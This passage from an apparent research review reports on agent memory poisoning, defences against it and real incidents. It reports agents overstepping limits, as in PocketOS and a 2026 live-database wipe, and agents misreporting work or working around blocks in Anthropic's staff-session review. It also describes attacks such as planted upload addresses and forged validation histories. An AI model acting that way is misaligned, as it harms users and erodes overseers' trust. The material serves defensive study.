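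Every model was less likely to store notes about actions than notes about conversation. But once shown the notes, GPT-5.4 followed action notes about twice as often as conversation notes, and GPT-5.5 followed them about one and a half times as often. Gemini and Kimi followed action notes slightly more often, and Claude and DeepSeek followed them less often, but these four differences are within the margins of error.

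This is close to a comparison between a chatbot and an agent, since the same models took part in ordinary conversations and in simulated tasks with tools. The scoring makes the GPT result more striking, because a conversation counted if the false memory had any detectable influence, while a task counted only if the agent performed or attempted the harmful action. But the false memories differed between the two settings, so researchers would need to plant the same one in both to isolate the effect of tools.

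Notes about stealing data show a similar contrast. In every model, they were one of the two hardest of five kinds of action note to plant, averaged over different attacks and defences. But once the notes were in context, each model followed them more often than any other kind, from 44% of the time for Claude to 67% for Gemini, across related and unrelated tasks combined. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that such an instruction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary workflow. An agent that regularly handles files has legitimate reasons to upload them, so a remembered upload address may not stand out.

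After the write stage, the planted notes' relevance to the task mattered most. The model that managed retrieval selected planted action notes for 94% to 98% of related tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The agents' use rate was 60% to 89% on related tasks and 6% to 17% on unrelated ones. With both effects combined, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time on unrelated tasks.

Other ways of retrieving notes gave less protection. When software always returned the five notes, out of 40 to 60, that were closest in meaning to the request, it returned planted action notes at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. Returning only five notes doesn't help much if the planted note is one of the few about how to carry out tasks.

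Action-note attacks rarely succeeded against Claude, almost entirely because it refused to write the notes. It often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. But it followed 60% of related action notes once they were in its context, so it would have much less protection if another program wrote to the same memory. Attacks that the researchers already knew to work also succeeded against Claude on its public website, so a determined attacker might still succeed despite the low average.

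A model's write rate also depends on the software around it and on the attack. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted notes when it ran with instructions and document formats modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. An earlier attack, based on a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to store 4.2% of the conversation notes, compared with 99.8% for the new attack. When a separate model decided what to save, the average write rate ranged from 24% to 64%, depending on which model made the decision.

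Models that didn't act on a planted note usually ignored it without telling the user. Gemini did not act on the harmful note in 94 agent tasks, and openly refused in only one of them. When the model ignores the note silently, the user has no reason to check the memory, and the note stays there and could influence a later task where it is more relevant.

### One bad result over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through longer sequences of tasks. They built 155 sequences from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, and added the text to one tool result, normally in the first task. The context was cleared before each later task, so the text could influence that task only through what the memory system retrieved. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

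This table covers sequences within a single field of work, with planted text that the researchers had not refined. Among tasks with a retrieval, "use rate" is the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Write rate | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Use rate | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |
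| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |

So even when the planted text came back, the agent carried out the attacker's aim no more than about a quarter of the time. These use rates are much lower than those of Pulipaka and colleagues, but the tests differ in important ways. Yang and colleagues used whatever tasks came next in the sequence, whether or not they suited the attack. They also counted a retrieval if only a fragment of the planted text came back, which might not have been enough to act on.

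The results also provide measured rates for the earlier calculation about a false note that lasts. The planted text affected 21% to 25% of the tasks in which the agent first read it. An average of 7.6 tasks followed in each sequence, and each attack affected about 0.6 to 1.6 of them on average. Because of memory, the attacks affected 2.6 to 6.7 times as many tasks after the first session as during it.

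That harm was concentrated in a minority of attacks. With Letta, 17% of sequences had at least one later task affected, and 15% of all later tasks were affected. This suggests that the text usually had no lasting effect, but influenced many tasks when it did.

The planted text also spread within memory. In 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved it, depending on the system, at least some of it came from entries written or altered after the original attack. An agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did, and that record becomes another copy that remains even if a user deletes the original.

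When the researchers used an automated process to adapt the text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9% and 46%. The use rate with Letta rose from 24% to 64%, although the text was retrieved only slightly more often. Better wording can thus raise the use rate a good deal, so the figures for unrefined text understate the risk from a skilled attacker.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

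Some agents store the reasons for past decisions as well as facts. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker forges those reasons. Their main example is an agent that must validate patient records before importing them into a hospital database. The forged memory entries describe the validation as already complete, and further entries cite the earlier ones to suggest a long history of safe imports. The agent then skips validation without being told to, because the check seems redundant.

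The researchers ran each task with a clean memory and again with the forged entries. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. With no defence, the attack worked in all 50 trials on the hospital agent with each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It worked 52% of the time on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o-mini.

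Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the gap to the other information each agent had. The hospital agent had to choose between importing directly and validating first, and nothing in its context contradicted the forged history. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, so both had evidence to weigh against their supposed memories.

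These figures assume the write stage has already succeeded. The attacker can add entries directly, perhaps through a compromised plugin, and can label them as the agent's own verified work. An attacker who controls only a web page would first have to get the agent to write such entries, which would lower the overall rate. The experiments also used old models and a simulated hospital and shop.

Even so, the attack exposes a weakness that a better model may not remove. An agent without a trustworthy record of its actions cannot tell a real validation from an invented one by rereading its notes. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the related point that an attacker who controls an entry can also make it pass any check that examines only that entry.

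### When memory already holds better evidence

Many attack experiments begin with an empty memory, so the planted note doesn't have to compete with genuine records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on an agent for health records to see how much this matters. The attacker tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. The researchers tried 50 versions of the attack, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which concerned the same patient.

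With GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67%. The planted instruction reached the model in about 27% of tests instead of all of them, because genuine records about the patient took its place. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 52.94% to zero, even though the planted instruction still reached the model almost every time. Sunil and colleagues think Llama followed the pattern in the correct examples instead.

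The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three. The attack's success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama, though the attacker in these tests also sent four poisoned requests rather than two. A longer list has room for both the genuine records and the false one.

This is a useful correction to the empty-memory results, but the study used only one pair of patients and one question. Its agent also found similar records by counting the letters that would have to change to turn one text into another. The researchers expect attacks to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records, but that may not be true, because records about other patients may never be retrieved in place of the planted one. An attacker could choose a patient, supplier or topic that the memory holds almost nothing about.

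MemoryDojo is a broader test with a newer model. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations before starting sequences that mixed the four fields of work. With four of the five memory systems, the agent still saved the planted text to memory more than 95% of the time. But it retrieved the text much less often, and the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. With A-MEM and Memora, the use rate was almost the same as in the same sequences without the earlier conversations, so those conversations helped mainly by crowding the planted text out of retrieval.

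Those lower rates still add up over a long run. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences had at least one affected task. With Letta, the attack affected no later tasks, compared with about 15% in the mixed sequences without the earlier conversations. Letta keeps a small core of notes always visible to the model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing material influenced which new notes entered that core. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable in its first weeks of use, at least with some memory systems.

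A reliable source of facts can also stop an agent from using a false note that it has retrieved. In a student project, a simulated finance assistant's memory contained planted false notes about matters such as the user's rent and pay. The notes reached its context in 96.5% of 600 trials but changed its answer in only 8.8%. The assistant also had the user's profile and, in about half the trials, part of a transaction ledger. It gave the false answer in 6.8% of trials with the ledger and 10.7% without it. That difference could be due to chance, so most of the assistant's resistance must have come from something else, such as the profile or the genuine notes still in its memory.

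In a much smaller test from the same project, the assistant used the false value in five of 18 answers when consulting its tools was optional, and in one of 18 when it was compulsory. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the assistant ran on a small model. But they are consistent with the results for forged reasoning, where the attack succeeded least often against agents that could see other evidence. A finance assistant can check the rent in a ledger, but it may have to ask the user to confirm a note about their preferences, because the ledger doesn't record those.

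## Tests of defences

A ledger that contradicts a false note about the rent helps only after the note has reached the model. Developers can also intervene earlier, by screening incoming text or limiting what the agent writes to memory, or later, by blocking a harmful action or repairing the damage. A defence can fail by letting an attack through or by disrupting ordinary work, so a useful test measures both.

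### Filters on incoming text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on the attacks in MPBench. Overt attacks contain a recognisable sign, such as a command to remember something or a recurring claim, while fact-like attacks read like ordinary information or a record of earlier work. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Overt attacks caught | Fact-like attacks caught | False alarms |
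|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the guard, had the best balance. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem when attacks are rare. If one document in 1,000 contains poison, PromptArmor would raise on average

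1 × 0.677 ≈ 0.7 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 16 would be real. With PIGuard, which catches far fewer attacks, about one in ten would be. These ratios are rough, because the published rates are consistent with a test on 300 harmless documents. If so, a 1% false-alarm rate means three false alarms, and the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 2.9%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If the software discards the document, the agent may be unable to finish the task. If it only stops the agent from saving anything from the document, the user loses at most a useful note, so a developer can tolerate many more false alarms.

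Dash and colleagues conclude from the retraining results that the weakness is structural, since a false fact can look exactly like a true one. But retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate for fact-like attacks by 28 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by only five, so it learned to tell some false facts from true ones. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, though, the retrained version would raise more than 100 false alarms for each poisoned document it caught.

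Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The best ones ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time, after training on as few as 125 documents. However, the poisoned documents all contained text designed to make the model store a memory, so they were closer to the overt attacks in MPBench.

A filter's results also depend on when it runs. In the *SkillJack* experiments, a language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned task records but only 11.4% of the skills that one agent system extracted from them. Harmless-looking descriptions explain part of the drop. In a sample of 30 skills, the model flagged 36.7% when it saw only their contents and 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. A developer should therefore screen the original record as well as the finished skill, and screen the skill's contents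 without its name or documentation.

### Instructions and training

Developers can also tell the model itself to be careful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simple instruction not to form memories from requests in outside text, and a longer version that an automated process refined against attacks. They also tried marking, which wraps outside text in labels and reminds the model not to save anything inside them. They then let the attacker search again for effective wording, with access to the defended prompt format. The table gives write rates for notes meant to change conversations.

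| Model | No defence | Refined instruction: original attack | Refined instruction: adapted attack | Simple instruction and marking: original attack | Simple instruction and marking: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
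| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The refined instruction appeared almost perfect until the attack was adapted to it. Kimi's write rate then rose tenfold, and DeepSeek's rose from almost nothing to 25.2% (the paper's text gives 21.8%). The simple instruction alone hardly helped the two GPT models, which still stored more than 90% of the notes.

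No single defence was best for every model. Marking protected Kimi against both versions of the attack but did little for DeepSeek. With the best tested defence for each model, the more successful version of the attack would succeed at most 3.4% of the time on five models and 25.2% on DeepSeek. To choose that defence, a developer needs to test the particular model against an attacker who knows the defence.

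Neither version of the instruction seems to make the models much less useful, since they still saved what users directly asked them to remember. That test doesn't show whether they would fail to save a useful fact from a document, such as a change to the employer's travel policy.

Training can make a model more resistant to injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by competing with a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their tasks. In one set of scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

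The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general capability or rise in unnecessary refusals. This is a large improvement, but the model had trained against the same attacker that tested it. Some kinds of attack also succeed more often than the average. One class worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports only that its success rate is now below 10%. Even at 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

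A model that resists injection may still save false notes to memory, because a plausible false fact contains no command to resist. OpenAI's results don't cover memory writes. In Yang and colleagues' memory tests, GPT-5.6 Luna still did what the attacker wanted in 21% to 25% of the tasks where it first read the planted text. Luna may be less resistant than Sol, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 0.05% figure to other models or attacks.

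### Checks when the agent writes and reads notes

Memory defences can check notes when the agent saves or retrieves them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 defences across ten models and 1,227 cases. Some attacks used a single false note. Others split a false claim over several notes that each looked harmless, or planted a note that took effect only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepared a monthly report. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted.

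| Defence | Single false note | Split claim | Dormant note | All attacks | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each new note | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 94.0% |
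| Weighting by source reliability at reading | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Combination | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most single false notes but missed more of the other two kinds of attack, because it ran on each note before the harm was visible. Weighting notes by source barely affected single false notes but cut the success of split claims by two thirds. A split claim works only if the agent retrieves several notes together, so ranking some of them lower can make it fail.

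Combining writing and reading checks reduced successful attacks by a factor of about six and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This was the best balance of security and accuracy in this comparison, although the attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the defences. A standard filter for text that a model predicts poorly lowered the share of correct answers to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of attacks succeed.

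Dash and colleagues recommend narrowing the rules on what an agent may store and recording where each note came from, but they tested neither. The closest evidence for narrower rules is their finding that OpenClaw stored about half as many planted notes as Hermes. The two agents also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much the storage rules contributed.

A provenance record must also be hard to forge. Karamchandani and colleagues labelled their forged memories as the agent's own verified work, and a simple provenance check accepted them. The software should therefore assign the label based on how the text arrived. If the agent summarises a user's request together with a web page, the summary's label should name both sources, or the page's claims will appear to come from the user.

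### Detecting forged reasoning

Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, a five-layer defence, to detect forged records of past decisions. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on the hospital agent, from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to zero on the shopping agent. It rejected none of the 326 genuine records and took less than a millisecond per write.

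Only one of SENTINEL's five layers had a measurable effect. Removing it restored the hospital attack's success rate to 100%, while removing any one of the other four left the rate at zero. The layer scores each record for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases, claims of a perfect history, and mentions of more earlier runs than the memory contains. The researchers took some of these signs from their own attack's templates, so the layer's good results against that attack are unsurprising. When they paraphrased the attack with full knowledge of the signs, SENTINEL gave little protection.

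A defence that looks for notes that disagree with the majority did worse. The hospital attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because the attacker had added enough forged records citing one another to become the majority. Agreement among notes is useful evidence only if the notes have separate origins. A log of tool calls that the agent can't edit would be a stronger check, because it would record whether a validation took place, however the attacker worded the claim.

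### Tagging bias in memory

Ma and colleagues tested dynamic memory tagging, a defence against the prejudice that agents absorb from their users. A separate auditor model checks a memory for bias and adds a tag giving the type of bias and whom it favours. The agent can then treat the memory as a user's opinion. The auditor can't see the agent's long-term memory, so earlier remarks can't influence it. The paper describes the tags inconsistently, in one place as added before storage and in another as added at retrieval.

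With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the auditor, tagging cut the growth in bias by 43% to 55% across two agent models and three memory systems. In the worst case, the bias score of DeepSeek as the agent rose by 2.55 instead of 5.65. With the small Llama-3.2-3B as the auditor, the growth ranged from 31% lower to 11% higher. With the LangMem memory system, a fixed instruction to stay neutral cut the growth by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude Haiku 3.

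A capable auditor can roughly halve the problem, but it requires extra model calls. Ma and colleagues report no effect on the agent's ordinary usefulness. Tagging addresses only prejudice that appears in the notes, so it does not help if the model already rates one group lower with an empty memory.

### Checks before an action

A monitor that examines actions can work without information about what caused them. *SkillJack* includes a small test of a monitor that blocks actions matching a list of risky patterns. On the first of two agent systems, the monitor stopped every attack in 15 tasks. Reviewing skills before they entered the library let one attack through. Using both defences let two through, apparently because the review removed some skills and the agent picked others whose actions weren't on the list.

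The difference between zero and two attacks in 15 could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. A developer who combines defences should test the combination. On the second system, the original list of 16 patterns left the attack rate at 85%. Expanding it to 54 patterns cut the rate to 20%, and adding the review cut it to 5%. The researchers wrote the extra patterns after seeing which attacks had got through, so new attacks might succeed more often. They also didn't measure how often the first system's monitor would block legitimate work.

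Facts that the model invents need a different check, because the resulting action may look normal. For example, booking a late flight is harmless unless the agent is relying on an airport shuttle that doesn't exist. For these errors, the evidence favours checks that use information from outside the model. Software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study recovered more often than computer-use agents because failing tests exposed their mistakes. In Singh and Pawar's chain, comparing numbers with reference values cut the survival of false figures by almost three quarters.

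Qwen3.5 flagged a larger share of the false figures than the first software check caught, even though it hadn't seen the accounts. But a model without the accounts can't supply the right number, and its detection rate doesn't show how many correct figures it would also have flagged. A fair comparison would give the model and the software the same accounts, then count the false figures each missed and the correct figures each flagged.

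A second call to the same model can also help if it is given different input. In the tagging experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 effectively audited a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent when the auditor had a narrow task and none of the agent's accumulated memory. A model that rereads an itinerary with the same context has neither advantage.

Source tracking could make checks at handoffs easier. Each claim would link to the page or tool result behind it, and each calculation to its inputs. In the Boeing example, the reviewer could then open the accounts and recalculate the 8.3% rise. Software could flag a shuttle claim that had no source. If the claim cited the hotel's page, a person or program would still have to read the page to find that it never mentions a shuttle. If the page itself were false, the link would show only where the false claim came from.

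### Repairing memory after an attack

Deleting a poisoned record often doesn't remove its effects. In *SkillJack*, poisoned skills triggered the attack in 10 of 25 tasks, and still did so in 8 of 25 after the researchers deleted the records from which the agent had learned them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this incomplete rollback. For example, a workflow that copied a preference may keep the old version after the preference is corrected.

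An agent repairing its memory can also delete good memories. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents' memories, then gave the agents a neutral request to repair them that didn't name the false content. Across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they did this and kept every required good memory in only 56.1%. A test that checked only for the poison would have missed most of the failed repairs.

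The results varied widely, and no memory system was best everywhere. With the A-MEM system, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, while Hermes did so in 21% to 49%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, so small differences are unreliable, but this gap is too large to dismiss.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a more systematic repair. Suppose a false note gives the employer's hotel limit as £250 instead of £150. Their software uses the agent's records to trace which claims, plans and later notes depended on it. The software keeps those that also have an independent source, deletes the false note, and reruns the affected steps that lead to the final answer, leaving unaffected work such as the flight search unchanged.

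The researchers tested this on 150 cases using GPT-4o. They counted a case as recovered if the new answer was right. They then repeated the request with the repaired memory to see whether the error returned. The fourth column combines the two results.

| Repair | Recovered | Error returned, among recovered cases | Recovered and stayed right | Good memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
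| Delete the notes the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Language model judges what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Targeted rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, rerunning most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Targeted rollback had the highest immediate recovery, but letting a model judge what to redo did slightly better when errors that later returned were counted. Rerunning most steps gave the most lasting repair but used about four times the resources of targeted rollback. On a second set of 50 cases, most with several poisoned notes, targeted rollback did better than the model's judgement on lasting recovery. About 64% of cases recovered and stayed right with targeted rollback, compared with 24% when a model judged what to redo.

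The researchers told every method which notes were faulty, so these results cover the easier half of the problem. The cases also hardly tested whether rollback can clean up notes derived from a false one. In the main test, the software examined 143 derived notes, judged that 141 had independent support, and quarantined none. Its rule is lenient. For example, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the false note.

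Repair can work much better with a complete record of what influenced each note. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) withdrew everything derived from an invalid source and then rebuilt it, which reduced agents' exposure to invalid memories from 70–94% to zero. Rebuilding everything may be unnecessary, since many derived notes are still true after their source changes. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a method that repaired 97–100% of wrong memories while leaving about 45% of the derived ones alone.

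Provenance also helps when nobody knows which notes are false. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, compared seven ways of cleaning a memory with 30 planted entries. It scored each one as

harmonic mean of (poison removed, usefulness kept) × resistance to the poison's return

A method that removed 90% of the poison, kept 70% of the usefulness and had a resistance of 80% would score 0.63. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while detectors that examined the content scored 0.036. The test favours methods that use the format's own provenance field, and deleting by source would also remove true facts the agent had learned from the web.

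A gentler option is to make suspect notes harder to retrieve and restore those that prove harmless. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), an agent for health records answered 85.0% of questions correctly with the best restoration setting and 67.4% with no restoration. Attack success was the same at both settings, so never restoring notes only made the agent less useful.

Repairing an agent's memory cannot undo a payment. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, logs an obligation to compensate for reversible actions and records the rest as irreversible effects, but it doesn't reverse actions itself. It also misses any derived note whose origin the software never recorded. Delaying large payments or booking refundable fares would give the other repairs time to work.

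### Coverage across the weaknesses

Most of these defences address only one weakness, and often only one form of it. The table marks a use as "possible" if it follows from how the defence works but these experiments didn't measure it.

| Defence | Hallucination | Inherited bias | Training-data poisoning | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on text | No | No | Tested, mostly weak | Tested, partial |
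| Instructions about outside text | No | No | No | Tested, varies by model |
| Dynamic memory tagging | No | Only bias stored in notes | No | No |
| SENTINEL | No | No | No | One attack, easily adapted |
| Checks against outside data | Tested | No | Possible | Possible |
| Source records | Possible | Possible, for stored guesses | Possible, for training data | Tested in repair |
| Action monitoring | Possible | No | Possible | Small tests |
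| Memory repair | Tested on distorted summaries | Possible, for stored guesses | No | Tested |

Source records and memory repair apply most widely because they can be used whether or not an attacker was involved. In 108 of Wang and colleagues' 150 main cases, the main fault was an outdated note, a note about the wrong user or a distorted summary, all of which can arise by accident. Source records could also show that a supposed preference for male candidates was the agent's guess from a recruiter's history.

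Cleaning an agent's memory does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights, so an agent with a poisoned model depends more on limits to its actions, such as a rule against sending customer data to unknown addresses. Inherited bias gets the least protection, because a monitor that checks one decision at a time will not flag an unfair choice that the rules permit.

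## Accidents in real use with no attacker

Agents also cause damage in ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. The best evidence comes from a developer's review of its own staff's sessions, because it also counts the sessions without problems. Publicly reported accidents show in more detail how the harm happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### 886 working sessions at Anthropic

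Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff. A Claude model searched the transcripts for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the problems and published one example from each of five groups.

| Failure | Cases out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
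| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The five clusters cover about 8% of the sample if no session appears in more than one. Unverified guesses were almost 14 times as common as outright invention, which was rare. In the published examples, the agent could easily have checked its guesses.

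In one session, an engineer switched on a change to a live system and asked the agent to watch for errors. The agent reported that everything looked healthy, and an hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. But it had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names. Once the problem was known, the agent underestimated its size by a factor of about 20. It also linked the incident to an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the change went live. That claim came from a subagent, a separate copy of the model working on part of the task. The main agent passed it on without comparing the times, and it was the user who noticed that it didn't make sense.

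This is a naturally occurring version of the handoff errors that Singh and Pawar planted in their experiment. Unlike their later agents, this agent had access to the original evidence, but didn't use it until a person objected.

Another session involved a new feature for storing customers' credentials. The agent opened a test session to check whether two credentials with the same name would conflict, but ran nothing in it. It still wrote that one customer's requests could be sent with another customer's credentials. Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof, and the agent found that the test session's log was empty. Checking such a log can show within seconds whether a test ran, but someone has to think to do it.

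Two of the examples involve memory. In one, the agent had saved a note to always record the user as the author of its code, because code written by an agent needed two approvals instead of one. It later followed the note while trying to get a change accepted, and a permission check stopped it. Nobody had planted the note, but it worked much like a poisoned memory, since the agent retrieved it and acted on it. In the other, the agent's memory already held a safe way to take screenshots, but the agent didn't look there first and built a tool that could have taken over the user's browser during a video meeting.

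The counts are probably too low. A model did the screening, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested often missed errors in agents' records. A false statement that no user questioned may also look normal in a transcript. Anthropic describes four more sessions as typical of staff experience, and three of them contain a mistake. In one, the agent called its code "verified by tonight's run" although it had changed the code after the run. The sessions were still mostly successful despite these mistakes.

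In September, Anthropic described a similar review for Mythos 5.1 but gave no counts. The model still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and it exaggerated how complete its work was. Reckless actions had become less common. Anthropic attributes this partly to better alignment and partly to stronger controls on destructive tools, so we can't tell how much the model itself improved. In the largest remaining group of reckless actions, the model destroyed its own work.

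### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder describes in detail how an AI agent deleted the company's live database (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage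 web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, which it had broken. The explanation fits what happened but is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes it after the event from whatever is in its context and can hallucinate a motive as easily as a fact.

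When Crane wrote the account, about 30 hours after the deletion, the newest available backup was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. According to Crane, Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the data and offered no way to restrict its tokens to particular tasks.

Railway disputes both points. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also keeps backups at another site, that the deletion made backups look unavailable, and that the company has since recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway's account of the backups is more convincing because the data was recovered. The two sides partly agree about tokens. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes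 that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token too much access.

At the time, a volume deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. If a chatbot had given PocketOS the same bad advice, an employee who followed it would probably have used the website and had two days to undo the deletion. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

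### July 2026: a live database used as scratch space

Three months later, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reconstructs the accident from the developer's Reddit post. The agent had permission to explore the code, run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

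The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases. To work out what changes a database needs, Prisma can replay the project's past changes in a "shadow database", a disposable copy. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog (Madden, 2026). The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

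Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated history that lacked two of them. The site lost its user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. Backups covered only part of the data, but the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

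The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test one, or it may have recognised the live database but not predicted that Prisma would wipe it. Labelling the database "production" would have helped only with the first error. A database login that couldn't delete tables would have prevented the loss in either case.

Madden argues that accidents like this are failures of tools, not agents. Prisma has an interest in that view, since the post promotes a new version with no shadow database. But Madden admits that when older versions of Prisma got stuck, they suggested a command that wiped the whole database, and that people lost data this way before agents did.

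Madden also describes error messages that name the option for overriding a safeguard. An agent trying to make the command succeed can add that option, and Madden attributes an earlier loss of 87 tables to this. Rahman and colleagues found that error messages help software agents recover from mistakes, but that depends on the message pointing towards a safe fix.

### September 2026: 48,218 files behind 614 pointers

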